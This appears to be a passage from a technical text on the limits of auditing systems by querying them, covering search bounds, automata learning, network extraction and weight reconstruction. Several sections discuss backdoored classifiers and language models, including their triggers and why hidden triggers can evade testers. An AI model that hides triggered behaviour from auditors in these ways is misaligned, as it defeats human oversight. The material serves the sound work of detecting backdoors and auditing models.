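An observer who can choose a system's inputs can look for questions to which the remaining explanations predict different answers. For example, the proposer could have found out which explanation of the responder's behaviour was right by offering 10 per cent in a game that both players knew was the last.

If the heater's threshold could be any of 100 temperatures, the observer can start by checking whether the heater is on at the middle of the range. Either answer rules out half the thresholds, and each later question can halve the rest. Seven questions are always enough to find the threshold, compared with an average of 150 examples drawn at random. In general, if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly, M candidates take about log₂ M yes-or-no answers, so a million take about 20.

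*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses a version of this method that works on any list of candidates. At each step, the observer asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards those that don't fit the answer. The observer plans only one question ahead. Finding the best plan for a whole series of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

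### The fewest answers that could be enough

However cleverly an observer chooses questions, there is a minimum number of answers. Suppose each answer has *a* possible values. The first question can turn out in *a* ways, each of which may lead to a different second question with *a* outcomes of its own, so *n* questions can produce at most *aⁿ* different records. The observer has to name a strategy from the record alone, and therefore can name at most *aⁿ* different strategies. To be sure of identifying any of M candidates, the observer needs *aⁿ* ≥ M, or

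*n* ≥ log M / log *a*.

With fewer questions, and all M candidates equally likely, the chance of naming the right one is at most *aⁿ*/M.

This floor can be very high even when every question splits the candidates perfectly. For the system with ten yes-or-no features and four actions, which has 4^1024 possible strategies, the floor is 1,024 queries, one for every state, so choosing the order of the questions gains nothing.

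*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) proves a related limit for auditors who want to know much less than the whole strategy, such as whether a web platform makes favourable decisions at the same rate for different groups. If the platform may try to manipulate the audit and its models can fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling.

### When each question can expose only a few candidates

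An observer can also need far more questions than the floor. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considers an unknown set that contains exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, where the observer may ask whether a particular string is in the set. Suppose an opponent has not yet picked the string and answers "no" as long as that leaves at least one string possible. Each "no" removes only one string, so the observer may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. For strings of twenty digits, that is 1,048,575 questions, compared with a floor of 20.

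Shihab and colleagues prove a more general result for policies. Their auditor can name any state and see the exact probability of every action there, which is more than most real auditors see. A set of M candidates has *b-sparse signatures* if, in every state, all but at most *b* of the candidates give the same "background" response. If the M candidates are equally likely, an auditor who makes *n* queries identifies the right one with probability at most

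(*nb* + 1)/M.

The proof follows an auditor with a fixed method for choosing questions.

1. As long as every response is the background one, the auditor has no differences between answers to adapt to, so the method leads to the same questions whichever candidate is present. Each of these questions could have exposed at most *b* candidates, and *n* of them could have exposed at most *nb*.
2. The chance that the system is one of those candidates is at most *nb*/M. The proof generously assumes that the auditor then identifies it.
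3. Otherwise, at least M − *nb* candidates fit the record equally well, and a guess among them is right with probability at most 1/(M − *nb*). Since this case has probability (M − *nb*)/M, it adds 1/M to the chance of success.
4. Adding the two parts gives (*nb* + 1)/M.

An auditor who chooses questions at random cannot beat this limit, because doing so is the same as picking a fixed method by chance, and the limit applies to every fixed method. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, an auditor therefore needs to ask at least ((1 − δ)M − 1)/*b* questions.

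The theorem also shows when a large Rashomon capacity makes auditing hard. This capacity is the number of bits needed to specify a near-optimal policy's occupancy measure to within 1/H. The auditor has to name an occupancy measure within 1/H of the system's. If the M candidates' occupancy measures are all more than 2/H apart, no single answer is within 1/H of two of them, so the auditor has to identify the right candidate. The capacity is then at least log₂ M. If it is close to log₂ M and *b* is small, each extra bit of capacity roughly doubles the number of queries needed, instead of adding one query.

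### The grid and the hidden branch

In the hidden-branch task described earlier, each of M candidates takes an unusual action only on its own branch. With H = 16M, any two candidates are at least 0.63/M apart, about five times the 2/H that the theorem requires. A query about one branch can expose only that branch's candidate, so *b* is 1. An auditor who asks about a new branch each time succeeds with probability exactly (*n* + 1)/M.

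With 1,024 branches, ten queries give the auditor a 1.1 per cent chance of naming the right candidate. The auditor needs 921 queries for a 90 per cent chance.

The 8 by 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes, more than three times as many candidates. The auditor asks what the system does in the first square, moves to the square where that action leads, and asks again. Half the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer rules out 1,716 of them. Thirteen queries are enough to reveal all fourteen steps, since the last step has only one possible direction.

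| Task | Candidates | Information floor | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 grid | 3,432 | 12 | 14 for certainty |
| Hidden branch | 1,024 | 10 | 921 for 90 per cent success |

How hard it is to tell the candidates apart therefore depends on how many of them each answer can rule out, rather than on the total number.

The grid also shows how much an auditor can gain by adapting. An auditor who had to choose all the questions in advance would need to ask about all 49 squares that offer a choice between right and down, because two strategies might differ in only one square and the route might pass through it. An auditor who adapts can skip most of these squares because each answer shows which ones no longer matter for the route. The auditor still does not know what the system would do in the skipped squares. At least 36 of the 49 lie off any given route, and they can be ignored only because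 Shihab and colleagues compare strategies by occupancy measure.

Shihab and colleagues also consider an auditor who starts with a list of reference policies and a set of states that separates them. In their hidden-branch task, an auditor with the complete list still needs 921 queries, which is evidence against their inference that drawing up the list is the hard part of an audit.

### How the answers overlap

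Knowing how often each answer occurs is not enough to predict how many questions are needed either. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows this with image classifiers that each contain a backdoor, so that a small pattern in the corner of an image makes the classifier return a particular target label. An observer faces one of 48 classifiers, knows how each would respond to each of 48 patterns, and has to find a pattern that triggers its backdoor.

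They built two families of 48 classifiers. In both families, the same patterns work on the same classifiers, and for every pattern, the same number of classifiers return each label. Yet an observer needs at most five queries in the first family and as many as 15 in the second.

The difference comes from which classifiers return the same label. In the first family, 32 of the classifiers each have an identifying number, and five of the queries each reveal a different binary digit of it. In the second family, the first query also reduces those 32 to 16, but later queries largely repeat the same distinction. In the worst case, they leave 14, then 13, then 12, and so on. Each query can single out at most one classifier from a group of 16, so by the sparse-signature theorem, certainty requires 15 queries. A few candidates that are hard to separate can therefore make a whole family difficult, even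 if most queries seem to split it well.

If the observer sees only whether the target label appeared, identifying the backdoor takes 47 queries in both families. The other labels are harmless mistakes, but they contain most of the information about which backdoor is present. Hwang and Seok trained neural networks to produce both sets of responses, and all 6,048 responses they checked, across families of 12, 24 and 48, matched the design.

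A different kind of question can help even more. Nowak considers candidates that each respond on one of N separate ranges of inputs. Finding the right range takes about N queries if the observer can test only one input at a time, but log₂ N questions are enough if the observer can ask whether the system responds anywhere within a chosen group of ranges. In Angluin's example, the observer could propose a set and ask for any member of the unknown set that is missing from the proposed one. One such question reveals the string. But someone would have to know the system well enough to answer it, because running the system on an input shows only how it responds to that input.

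### Noisy answers

Many systems act partly at random, so an auditor may see only a single action instead of the exact probabilities that the previous results assume. This is a modest problem if good questions exist. Suppose the observer misreads whether the heater is on 10 per cent of the time, independently on each try. A bound from Nowak shows that asking each of the seven questions 31 times, or 217 queries in total, and taking the majority answers identifies the threshold with at least 95 per cent probability. Under suitable conditions, a method that gradually shifts weight between candidates, without discarding any, needs fewer queries than this repetition as the number of candidates grows.

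Noise is much more expensive when the auditor does not know where to look. Shihab and colleagues consider M places where a trigger might be. In a normal system, the actions at all of them follow the same probabilities, *p*₀. In an abnormal system, one unknown place follows different probabilities, *p*₁. The auditor only has to decide which kind of system it is. If the chances of a false alarm and of a miss are to add up to no more than one in three, the auditor needs a number of samples of the order of

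M/β,

where β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p*₀ to *p*₁. It measures how much one sample at the right place helps to tell the two kinds of system apart.

If the auditor takes *n* samples, each of the M places gets *n*/M on average. The average information about a place is *n*β/M, and the auditor can't decide reliably until this reaches a certain level. Sampling some places more means sampling others less, and if the system is normal, its outputs don't show which places to sample less.

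In one of their examples, an action has a probability of 1/2 everywhere except at the trigger, where it has a probability of 1/2 + ρΔ. For such small differences, β is proportional to ρ²Δ². With 64 candidate triggers, ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the action's probability rises from 50 to 52 per cent, and the scale is

64 / (0.1² × 0.2²) = 64 / 0.0004 = 160,000 samples.

This is an order of magnitude, not an exact minimum. Including the constants in the proof gives a guaranteed minimum of about 71,000. A practical detector that scans all the places might need more, and the paper's conservative estimate is 3.3 million. If the trigger changed the probability by four percentage points, the order-of-magnitude figure would fall to 40,000.

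The law is not very informative when signals are strong. For an agent that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout, Shihab and colleagues consider a trigger that swaps the agent's usual action for a worse one. With β at 3.61 and 100 candidate screens, M/β is 28 samples. But each sample tests one screen, so the auditor would need at least 67 samples even if sampling the right screen once always exposed the trigger.

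### Triggers scattered at random

A tester may not need to identify the strategy at all, only to estimate how much harm it would do. Srivastava's bound for testers who choose their own inputs concerns this task. It again compares a safe system with one that differs only on trigger inputs, where the average loss changes by L. This time, a random rule that the tester cannot see makes each input a trigger with probability ε. After *m* adaptive queries, the worst-case expected error in estimating the loss in use is at least

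(εL/4)(1 − *m*ε).

Each new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, however the tester chooses it and however many earlier inputs were not triggers, so the chance of finding any trigger in *m* queries is at most *m*ε. If the tester finds none, some error is unavoidable for the same reason as with random tests, but the systems' losses in use now differ by εL on average.

The error is tiny, however. With ε = 0.001, L = 0.4 and 100 queries, the bound is 0.00009. In the self-driving car example, the bound for random tests was 0.045 after the same number of queries, because snow was rare in testing but common in use. But randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. A tester who made no queries and assumed the unsafe system was safe would be wrong by only 0.0004 on average.

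The bound therefore shows that clever questions do not help to find such triggers, but it does not show that missing them does much harm. The harm is large only if a trigger is disproportionately likely to appear in deployment. This could happen if users rely on a few inputs that happen to be triggers, though a tester who knew those inputs could try them directly. It could also happen if someone who knows the trigger uses it deliberately. Cryptographic results show that, under standard but unproven assumptions, a system could have triggers that a person with secret information can use at will but that no tester with realistic computing power could find by querying.

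### Whether real systems are this hard to search

Researchers built these hard cases for their proofs. Shihab and colleagues say they constructed the hidden-branch task to isolate the difficulty, and Srivastava notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models hide triggers this way. Hwang and Seok produced hard cases in trained networks, but only by training the networks to give the required responses.

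Hard cases can be simple and natural. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that a function that is 0 everywhere except at one input has a very short description. The description only has to state that there is one exception and where it is, which takes about log₂ N bits for N inputs. An exception to the simple light's rule after one sequence of twenty presses takes about 20 bits to specify. An observer who assumes that the system follows a simple rule would therefore struggle to rule out such an exception.

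Even the best method for finding the exception, trying inputs at random without repetition, takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average, or about 524,000 for the light, according to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018). Showing that no exception exists takes even more queries. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, without other information, a deterministic method has to query all N inputs before it can correctly declare a system safe, because the last input could still be the exception after N − 1 clean answers.

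A real system might be easier to search because similar inputs often lead to similar behaviour. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives the example of linear classifiers, which in two dimensions divide inputs with a straight line. A small change in the input changes the answers of only a few candidates. If most candidates answer "yes" at one point and "no" at another, an observer can move between the points in small steps and find one where the candidates split almost evenly. Using this idea, Nowak proves that about 35 queries are enough to identify one of a million linear classifiers in any number of dimensions, if the observer can query any point.

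Similarity between neighbours is not enough by itself. Of the 1,048,576 rivals of the simple light, only two give different answers to any two sequences of twenty presses, so the similarity could hardly be greater. But on every sequence, almost all the machines give the same answer. The majority never switches from one answer to the other, so no sequence splits the machines evenly.

Choosing questions adaptively helps more if a trigger covers a wide range of inputs. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difficulty with the *star number*, the largest number *s* for which a class contains one central strategy and *s* others, each differing from it on exactly one of *s* chosen inputs. The simple light and its rivals have a star number of at least 1,048,576, while threshold rules like the heater's have a star number of 2. If answers are noise-free and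 the star number is finite, the number of queries needed to reduce the error rate to ε grows roughly with log(1/ε). If the star number is infinite, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, so its dependence on ε is no better than with random examples.

Suppose a heater malfunctions over one unbroken range of temperatures between 1 and 100 degrees. If the range could be a single degree, the observer may need 99 queries to find it. If it covers at least 20 degrees, testing 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees either finds a malfunction or shows that the range is 81 to 100. Repeatedly halving the gap around each edge then locates both edges, for a total of at most 14 queries. For ranges that cover at least a fraction *w* of a continuous scale, Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is about 2/*w*, so a guaranteed minimum width keeps the number of queries manageable.

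This advantage fades when a system's input has many dimensions. *Neural Design for Genetic Perturbation Experiments* (2022) considers the search for an input whose output is within ε of the highest possible. If the observer knows only that the output never changes faster than the input, the search can take at least (1/(4ε))^*d* queries in *d* dimensions. With ε = 0.05, that is 25 queries in two dimensions and 9,765,625 in ten. Smoothness helps much less than a simple overall form: if the observer knows or correctly assumes that the output is a weighted sum of the ten input values, ten queries reveal all the weights.

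Part of a trigger sometimes works on its own, which could guide a search even when the full trigger is rare. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a model with the trigger "tell me seriously". The full phrase produced the planted behaviour 99.23 per cent of the time, and the word "seriously" alone produced it 20.94 per cent of the time. Suppose an observer knows that a trigger consists of three words from a list of 1,000, which allows a billion possible phrases. If one of the words works by itself a fifth of the time, and the behaviour almost never occurs otherwise, trying every word 14 times gives a 96 per cent chance that this word will produce the behaviour at least once. That takes 14,000 queries, after which the observer can look for the other two words.

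Backdoors can also respond to inputs other than the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also produced harmful responses in backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Extra triggers shorten even a blind search. If *w* of N inputs are triggers, finding one takes (N + 1)/(*w* + 1) queries on average, so having 1,023 triggers instead of one among the light's 1,048,576 sequences would reduce the average from about 524,000 to 1,024.

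These signs may still be faint. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a language model with a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

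## Testing systems that have memory

A system with memory can respond to the same input differently at different times. The bar of a turnstile, for example, stays locked if somebody pushes it before inserting a coin, but turns if they push it afterwards. An observer who tests the coin and the push separately, resetting the turnstile in between, will never see the bar move. Each test therefore has to be a sequence of inputs, and even two possible inputs give infinitely many sequences.

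The simplest model of a system with memory is a *finite-state machine*. It has a finite number of states, including a starting state, and each combination of state and input determines the output and the next state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) describes a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. Inserting a coin unlocks it without any visible response, so an observer has to push the bar to find out which state it is in.

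Two states are *distinguishable* if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs depending on which of the two states the machine starts in. Otherwise they are equivalent, and merging them gives a smaller machine that behaves the same way.

### What a limit on the number of states makes possible

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an observer can learn about a machine by giving it inputs without looking inside. Zetzsche (2023), in *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning*, credits Moore with showing that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the observer knows nothing else about it. As with the student's two-button light, another machine could always give the same outputs through the longest test and different ones afterward.

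A limit on the number of states makes identification possible. If two machines have at most *n* states each and the observer can reset them, any difference in their responses will show up on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs. The proof goes back to Moore and involves sorting the states of both machines, at most 2*n* in total, into groups.

1. Two states start in the same group if they give the same output for every single input. If the machines differ at all, there are at least two groups.
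2. The next round splits any group whose states respond differently to some sequence of two inputs. Later rounds use sequences of three, four and so on.
3. If a round splits nothing, no later round will. Each round before that adds at least one group.
4. There can never be more than 2*n* groups, so the splitting is over by round 2*n* − 1. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the machines behave identically.

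For a system with *k* possible inputs and at most *n* states, there are *k*^(2*n*−1) sequences of 2*n*−1 inputs, and trying them all leaves only one possible behaviour. For a two-button light with at most four states, that means 128 tests of seven presses each, or about 15 minutes at one press a second. For ten buttons and at most ten states, it means 10¹⁹ tests.

Cleverer methods need far fewer tests for many machines, but Moore's example of a combination lock shows why every method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Suppose a lock has *k* buttons and a code of length *n*. It needs only *n* states, because it tracks only the number of correct digits entered so far. A wrong digit sends it back to the start, and it gives no sign of progress until it opens. An observer who wants to rule out every such lock has to try all *k*ⁿ codes, and since each press can complete at most one code,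 this takes at least *k*ⁿ presses. With ten buttons, each extra digit adds one state and multiplies the minimum number of presses by ten, so a four-digit code takes at least 10,000 presses and a six-digit code at least a million.

The silent lock is hard because five of its six states respond identically to any single press, and the sequences that distinguish them are parts of the unknown code. If the lock clicked after every correct digit, it would still have six states, but an observer could find the six digits one at a time in at most 60 tests, so the difficulty does not come from the number of states.

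### Learning a machine with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) avoids this search by assuming somebody can answer two kinds of question. A *membership query* gives the machine a sequence and returns its output. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed complete machine always behaves like the real one. If it doesn't, the answer includes a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the two differ.

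Zetzsche works through a small example, restated here as a light with one button. The light is on at the start, off after one press, and on after two or more. The learner, who doesn't know this, records the results in an *observation table*. Each row is a sequence of presses that leads to some state, and each column is a continuation that might distinguish that state from others.

The first column shows the light with no further presses. The light is on after no presses and off after one, so the machine must be in a different state after one press. After two presses the light is on again, which matches the first row, so the learner assumes that two presses return the machine to its starting state. The learner therefore proposes a machine with two states that switches the light with every press.

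An equivalence query now returns three presses as a counterexample, because after them the proposed machine's light is off but the real machine's light is on. The learner adds a column for every ending of the counterexample (one, two and three more presses) and fills in the table with membership queries.

| Presses so far | No more | One more | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | on | on |
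| 1 | off | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | on | on |

The row for two presses no longer matches the row for none, so two presses lead to a third state. The row for three presses matches the row for two, so another press leaves the machine in that state. A second equivalence query confirms the new three-state machine. The learner has used seven membership queries, for sequences of zero to six presses.

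The result is always the unique smallest machine with the observed behaviour. Any two distinct rows disagree in some column, so every correct machine needs a separate state for each. The proposed machine has one state per distinct row, so no correct machine can be smaller. The table also shows which row each input leads to, so a correct machine of the same size must have the same transitions and can differ only in the names of its states.

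This uniqueness applies to the behaviour of deterministic machines, not to how they work inside. The two versions of the electronic lock that opens on 0-1-1-0 have different circuits, but L* would draw the same five-state diagram for both. If a diagram may allow several next states for the same input, the smallest diagram is not always unique. Zetzsche shows two different five-state diagrams of this kind that accept the same sequences.

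### What an equivalence query adds

An equivalence query covers all sequences at once, including those the learner hasn't tried with membership queries. For a silent lock with ten buttons and a six-digit code, the learner would first propose a machine that never opens, and the counterexample could be the code itself. After that, L* needs fewer than 1,000 membership queries to learn the whole lock. In general, the number of steps L* takes grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

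Whoever answers the equivalence query still has to do the exponential search. Angluin also showed that a learner who knows the number of states can learn the machine from membership queries alone, but may need exponentially many.

An equivalence query is easy to answer with both diagrams, because a program can follow the two machines in parallel and check each pair of states they reach. Murjani and Patel's algorithm for comparing two candidates works this way, and took 4.65 seconds to check 1,001,000 pairs. An observer who has only one diagram and a machine whose states are hidden cannot run this search. In *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) call the equivalence query impossible for practitioners, who can only approximate it by testing.

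### Replacing equivalence queries with tests

One approximation compares the proposed machine with the system on random sequences. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) describes a common way to generate them, which is to pick each input at random and stop with a fixed probability at every step. As with the robot and the fire door, if the machine and the system agree on all 2,995 sequences tested, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on less than one in 1,000 sequences generated this way.

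That guarantee is of little use for a lock. If the probability of stopping is one in ten, the sequences contain nine presses on average, and each sequence has at most about a one in 188,000 chance of opening a silent lock with ten buttons and a six-digit code. The learner would very probably accept a machine that never opens.

The other approximation chooses tests that are certain to expose any difference, provided the system has at most a stated number of states. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently developed the classic version, the *W-method*, in the 1970s. Each test has three parts:

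- a sequence that leads to a known state
- up to *e* + 1 arbitrary inputs, where *e* is the number of extra states the system might have beyond those in the diagram
- a sequence that helps to distinguish the state the system should now be in from the others

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be treated as another two-button light. This one is on exactly when the press before last was a 1, which takes four states. The sequences that reach them are no presses, 1, 11 and 10. To distinguish the states, the observer looks at the light, presses 1 and looks again. If there are no extra states and the observer watches the light throughout, the method reduces to five tests: 1111, 1101, 1011, 1001 and 01. Any machine with at most four states that passes all five will behave correctly on every sequence, however long. Allowing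 for one extra state requires ten tests, and allowing for two requires 20.

For *n* known states and *k* inputs, the number of tests is of the order of

*n*² · *k*^(*e*+1),

according to Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*. With ten known states and ten inputs, each extra state multiplies the work by ten.

| Possible extra states | Tests | Time at one test a second |
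|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 12 days |
| 6 | 1,000,000,000 | 32 years |

Later methods often need fewer tests in practice, but Larrauri and Bloem note that the W-method is already optimal in the worst case. The extra states could form a combination lock. With *e* extra states tracking how much of the combination has been entered, the system could behave normally unless somebody enters one particular sequence of *e* + 1 inputs, so a tester has to try every sequence of that length.

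A small limit on extra states is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a single hidden bit of memory can double the number of states. A system with ten known states could therefore have ten extra ones, for which the formula gives 10¹³ tests. At one test a second, these would take over 300,000 years.

### Assumptions other than a limit on states

Vaandrager and Melse limit how far away the unknown states can be instead of how many there are. The tester starts with a set of input sequences that reach the known states and assumes that every other state is at most *d* further inputs away. The number of states within *d* inputs can grow exponentially with *d*, so this assumption covers far larger systems.

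They prove that the W-method and several of its successors already provide this stronger guarantee. Tests designed for *e* extra states also work for any system whose unknown states are all within *e* steps of a known one. One of their examples is a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP software, which manages internet connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. Under the old guarantee, tests for two extra states covered systems with up to 57 states. The same tests also cover systems with up to 9,309 states, if every unknown state is within two steps of a known one.

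Some methods need fewer tests because they don't provide this protection. For the turnstile, the SPYH method produces five short tests that expose every faulty machine with at most three states. Vaandrager and Melse found a faulty five-state machine that passes all five tests, although each of its states is within one step of the known states. It responds incorrectly to the sequence coin, push, coin, push.

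Vaandrager and Melse's assumption still excludes long triggers. A machine that acts like the simple light except after one sequence of twenty presses has states far more than two or three steps from the ordinary ones. The number of tests still grows exponentially with the distance, and they leave open how often the faults in real systems are close enough for their guarantee to apply. But they cite experiments on an airbag controller and a train speed monitor in which tests from the W-method and a close relative found many more planted faults than random tests did, even among faults that the guarantee doesn't cover.

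Kruger and colleagues try fewer inputs in the middle of each test. Their example is a coffee machine that takes a one-euro coin and has buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. In the learner's current diagram, the espresso and tea buttons never change the state. A full set for two extra states contains 112 tests, but leaving those buttons out of the middle part cuts this to 12. The shorter set would miss a hidden state that can be reached only by pressing tea.

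Since a tester cannot check such assumptions from outside, Kruger and colleagues switch between several sets of tests, including the full one, and increasingly favour the sets that have already found counterexamples. They tried this on 23 models of industrial machines with 25 to 289 states, allowing 100 million inputs for each attempt. Their program learned 12 of the models in at least 80 per cent of attempts, while the standard method did so for only three. The improvement was small for smaller systems.

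An engineer can also give the learner facts about the system. In *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, Fica and Otop (2025) express these facts as rules for replacing one sequence with another. For example, a rule can replace closing a connection twice with closing it once, because both have the same effect. The learner can then work out some answers without a query. Fica and Otop report that the learner needs substantially fewer queries, but warn that a wrong rule can prevent it from ever finding the correct machine.

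In all these methods, if the assumption is true, passing every test proves that the system matches the diagram on every sequence. If the assumption is false, passing proves only that the two agree on the sequences tested, though a failed test still proves that the diagram is wrong.

### Extracting machines from recurrent neural networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal list of numbers after each. It therefore works like a state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L* to extract finite state machines that imitate networks trained to accept or reject sequences.

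Running the network answers membership queries. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues used the network's internal numbers to build a second, rougher machine, which at first treats all the network's internal states as one. When the rough machine and the L* machine give different answers for a sequence, the program runs the network on it. If the L* machine is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits one of the rough machine's states in two and compares the machines again.

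Every counterexample found this way is real, and every state in the extracted machine comes from the network's responses to actual inputs. But the two machines can agree with each other while both differ from the network. The process can also take a very long time and produce machines with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues stopped it at a time or size limit and kept the latest machine. They report that these unfinished machines still predicted the networks' outputs well on other sequences.

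Comparing the networks with the extracted machines also revealed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. Some networks scored perfectly on their training and test data for simple rules, yet the comparison quickly found short sequences they misclassified. An extracted machine can thus help find errors even if nobody can prove that it matches the network.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to networks that output a number instead of a yes or no. The extracted machines ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks and approximated them more accurately than machines from a simpler extraction method. However, the networks tested had learned from randomly generated finite machines, so a good finite approximation was likely to exist.

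A harder test used a network trained on nested brackets, which no finite machine can handle perfectly because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. The extracted machines matched the network only up to a certain depth. Tests on shallow nesting alone would not have revealed this limit.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues look for violations of a particular rule, which doesn't require reproducing the whole network. They check each candidate machine that L* produces against the rule. When a machine breaks the rule on some sequence, they run the network on that sequence, and if the network breaks the rule too, they have found a fault. A loop in the machine can also suggest a family of similar faults. This method found misclassified sequences faster than random testing or than extracting a machine first and checking it afterwards.

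### Language-model agents

L* is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. The agent's inputs are text, and if the vocabulary contains 100,000 words and word fragments, each extra state multiplies the number of tests the W-method needs by 100,000. The agent may also act differently when given the same input twice. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) adds that running thousands of queries on an agent that operates real software is impractical. It therefore proposes a method that uses only two to ten recordings to work out which states every successful run has to visit.

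In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) also worked from recordings of an agent, which tried to gain full control of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each. A language model first sorted the agent's commands and the computer's replies into broad categories. A second program then merged points in the runs that had similar continuations, producing a Markov chain for each computer.

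On one computer, the agent could run any command as an administrator without a password. After discovering this, it took control immediately in 30 per cent of cases and explored unnecessarily first in the rest. If each of the 20 runs passed through that point once, 30 per cent is six runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent. Twenty runs also have a 36 per cent chance of missing something the agent does in one run out of 20. The chain describes both the agent and that computer, so it does not show how the agent would respond to output that the computer never produced.

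Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains contained useful knowledge by turning them into hints for a smaller language model. The model took control in 3 of 60 attempts without hints and in 17 with the best of four kinds of hint. This is good evidence that the chains recorded ways of doing the task, but the experiment did not test how well they predict the original agent's next action.

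*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It builds small state machines from recorded agent runs in eight datasets and uses them to predict an agent's next step and whether its run will fail. The machines link each kind of step to the kinds that came directly after it in the recordings. They are quick to build, but a machine that tracks only the latest step cannot represent an agent whose next action depends on something it read ten steps earlier.

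## Reconstructing a neural network from its answers

A state machine extracted from a neural network imitates the network's outputs but doesn't reveal its weights. With well-chosen inputs and precise answers, an observer can sometimes recover almost all the weights. This is the strongest evidence that outputs can reveal a whole strategy, since a copy with the same weights gives the same output on every input, including those nobody has tried.

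Most of these results concern networks built from *ReLU units* (rectified linear units). Such a unit multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. If the total *z* is positive, the unit is active and outputs *z*. Otherwise it outputs zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, the network's output changes at a constant rate as the input changes. When a unit switches, the rate usually changes abruptly. The graph of the output therefore consists of straight pieces, and the borders between them contain information about individual units.

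### Two hidden units worked by hand

Suppose an observer knows that a network has one input *x* and two hidden ReLU units. The network's output is a weighted sum of the two units' outputs, plus a constant. The observer tries six inputs.

| Input | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 15 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The first two answers lie on the line 12 − 3*x*, the next two on 10 − *x* and the last two on 2*x* − 2. The network has only two units, so its graph can bend in at most two places. The only way to fit all six answers with two bends is to join the three lines where they cross, at *x* = 1 and *x* = 4, so the observer now knows the output for every possible input.

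The bends also reveal the units. The slope rises by 2 at *x* = 1 and by 3 at *x* = 4, but each unit could be active on either side of its bend. If neither were active on the far left, the slope there would be 0. It would be −2 if only the first unit were active there, −3 if only the second were, and −5 if both were. The slope is −3, so the network computes

2 · ReLU(*x* − 1) + 3 · ReLU(4 − *x*).

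### What outputs never reveal

The second term could also be 1 · ReLU(12 − 3*x*) or 6 · ReLU(2 − *x*/2). The output stays the same if you multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the output either, so neither ambiguity matters for predicting behaviour.

Outputs also can't reveal the incoming weights of a unit that never affects them, such as one that is never active. Whether outputs can reveal a unit's weights depends on which inputs the observer can use. If the two-unit network accepted only inputs from 0 to 3, the second unit would always be active and would add a straight line to the output, so the answers would not show that it switches off at 4.

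Some networks have further ambiguities. The formulas

2 · ReLU(*x* − 1) + 2 · ReLU(4 − *x*) and 2 · ReLU(1 − *x*) + 2 · ReLU(*x* − 4) + 6

give the same output for every *x*. Between 1 and 4, both units are active in the first network and neither is active in the second. This ambiguity depends on the two bends being exactly equal, so a tiny change to one weight would remove it. Others are more robust. If two connected units in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time, small changes to the weight between them have no effect on the output.

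### When the borders determine the weights

Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line if the network has two inputs, and along a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent if it has more. The position and angle of this border give the unit's weights and bias, apart from their scale and sign. The border of a second-layer unit changes direction where it crosses a first-layer border, because one of the unit's inputs switches on or off there. The size of that change reveals the weight between the two units.

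Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the borders determine the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to order and scaling, under four conditions:

- every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer
- the network follows a different linear rule on each side of every border
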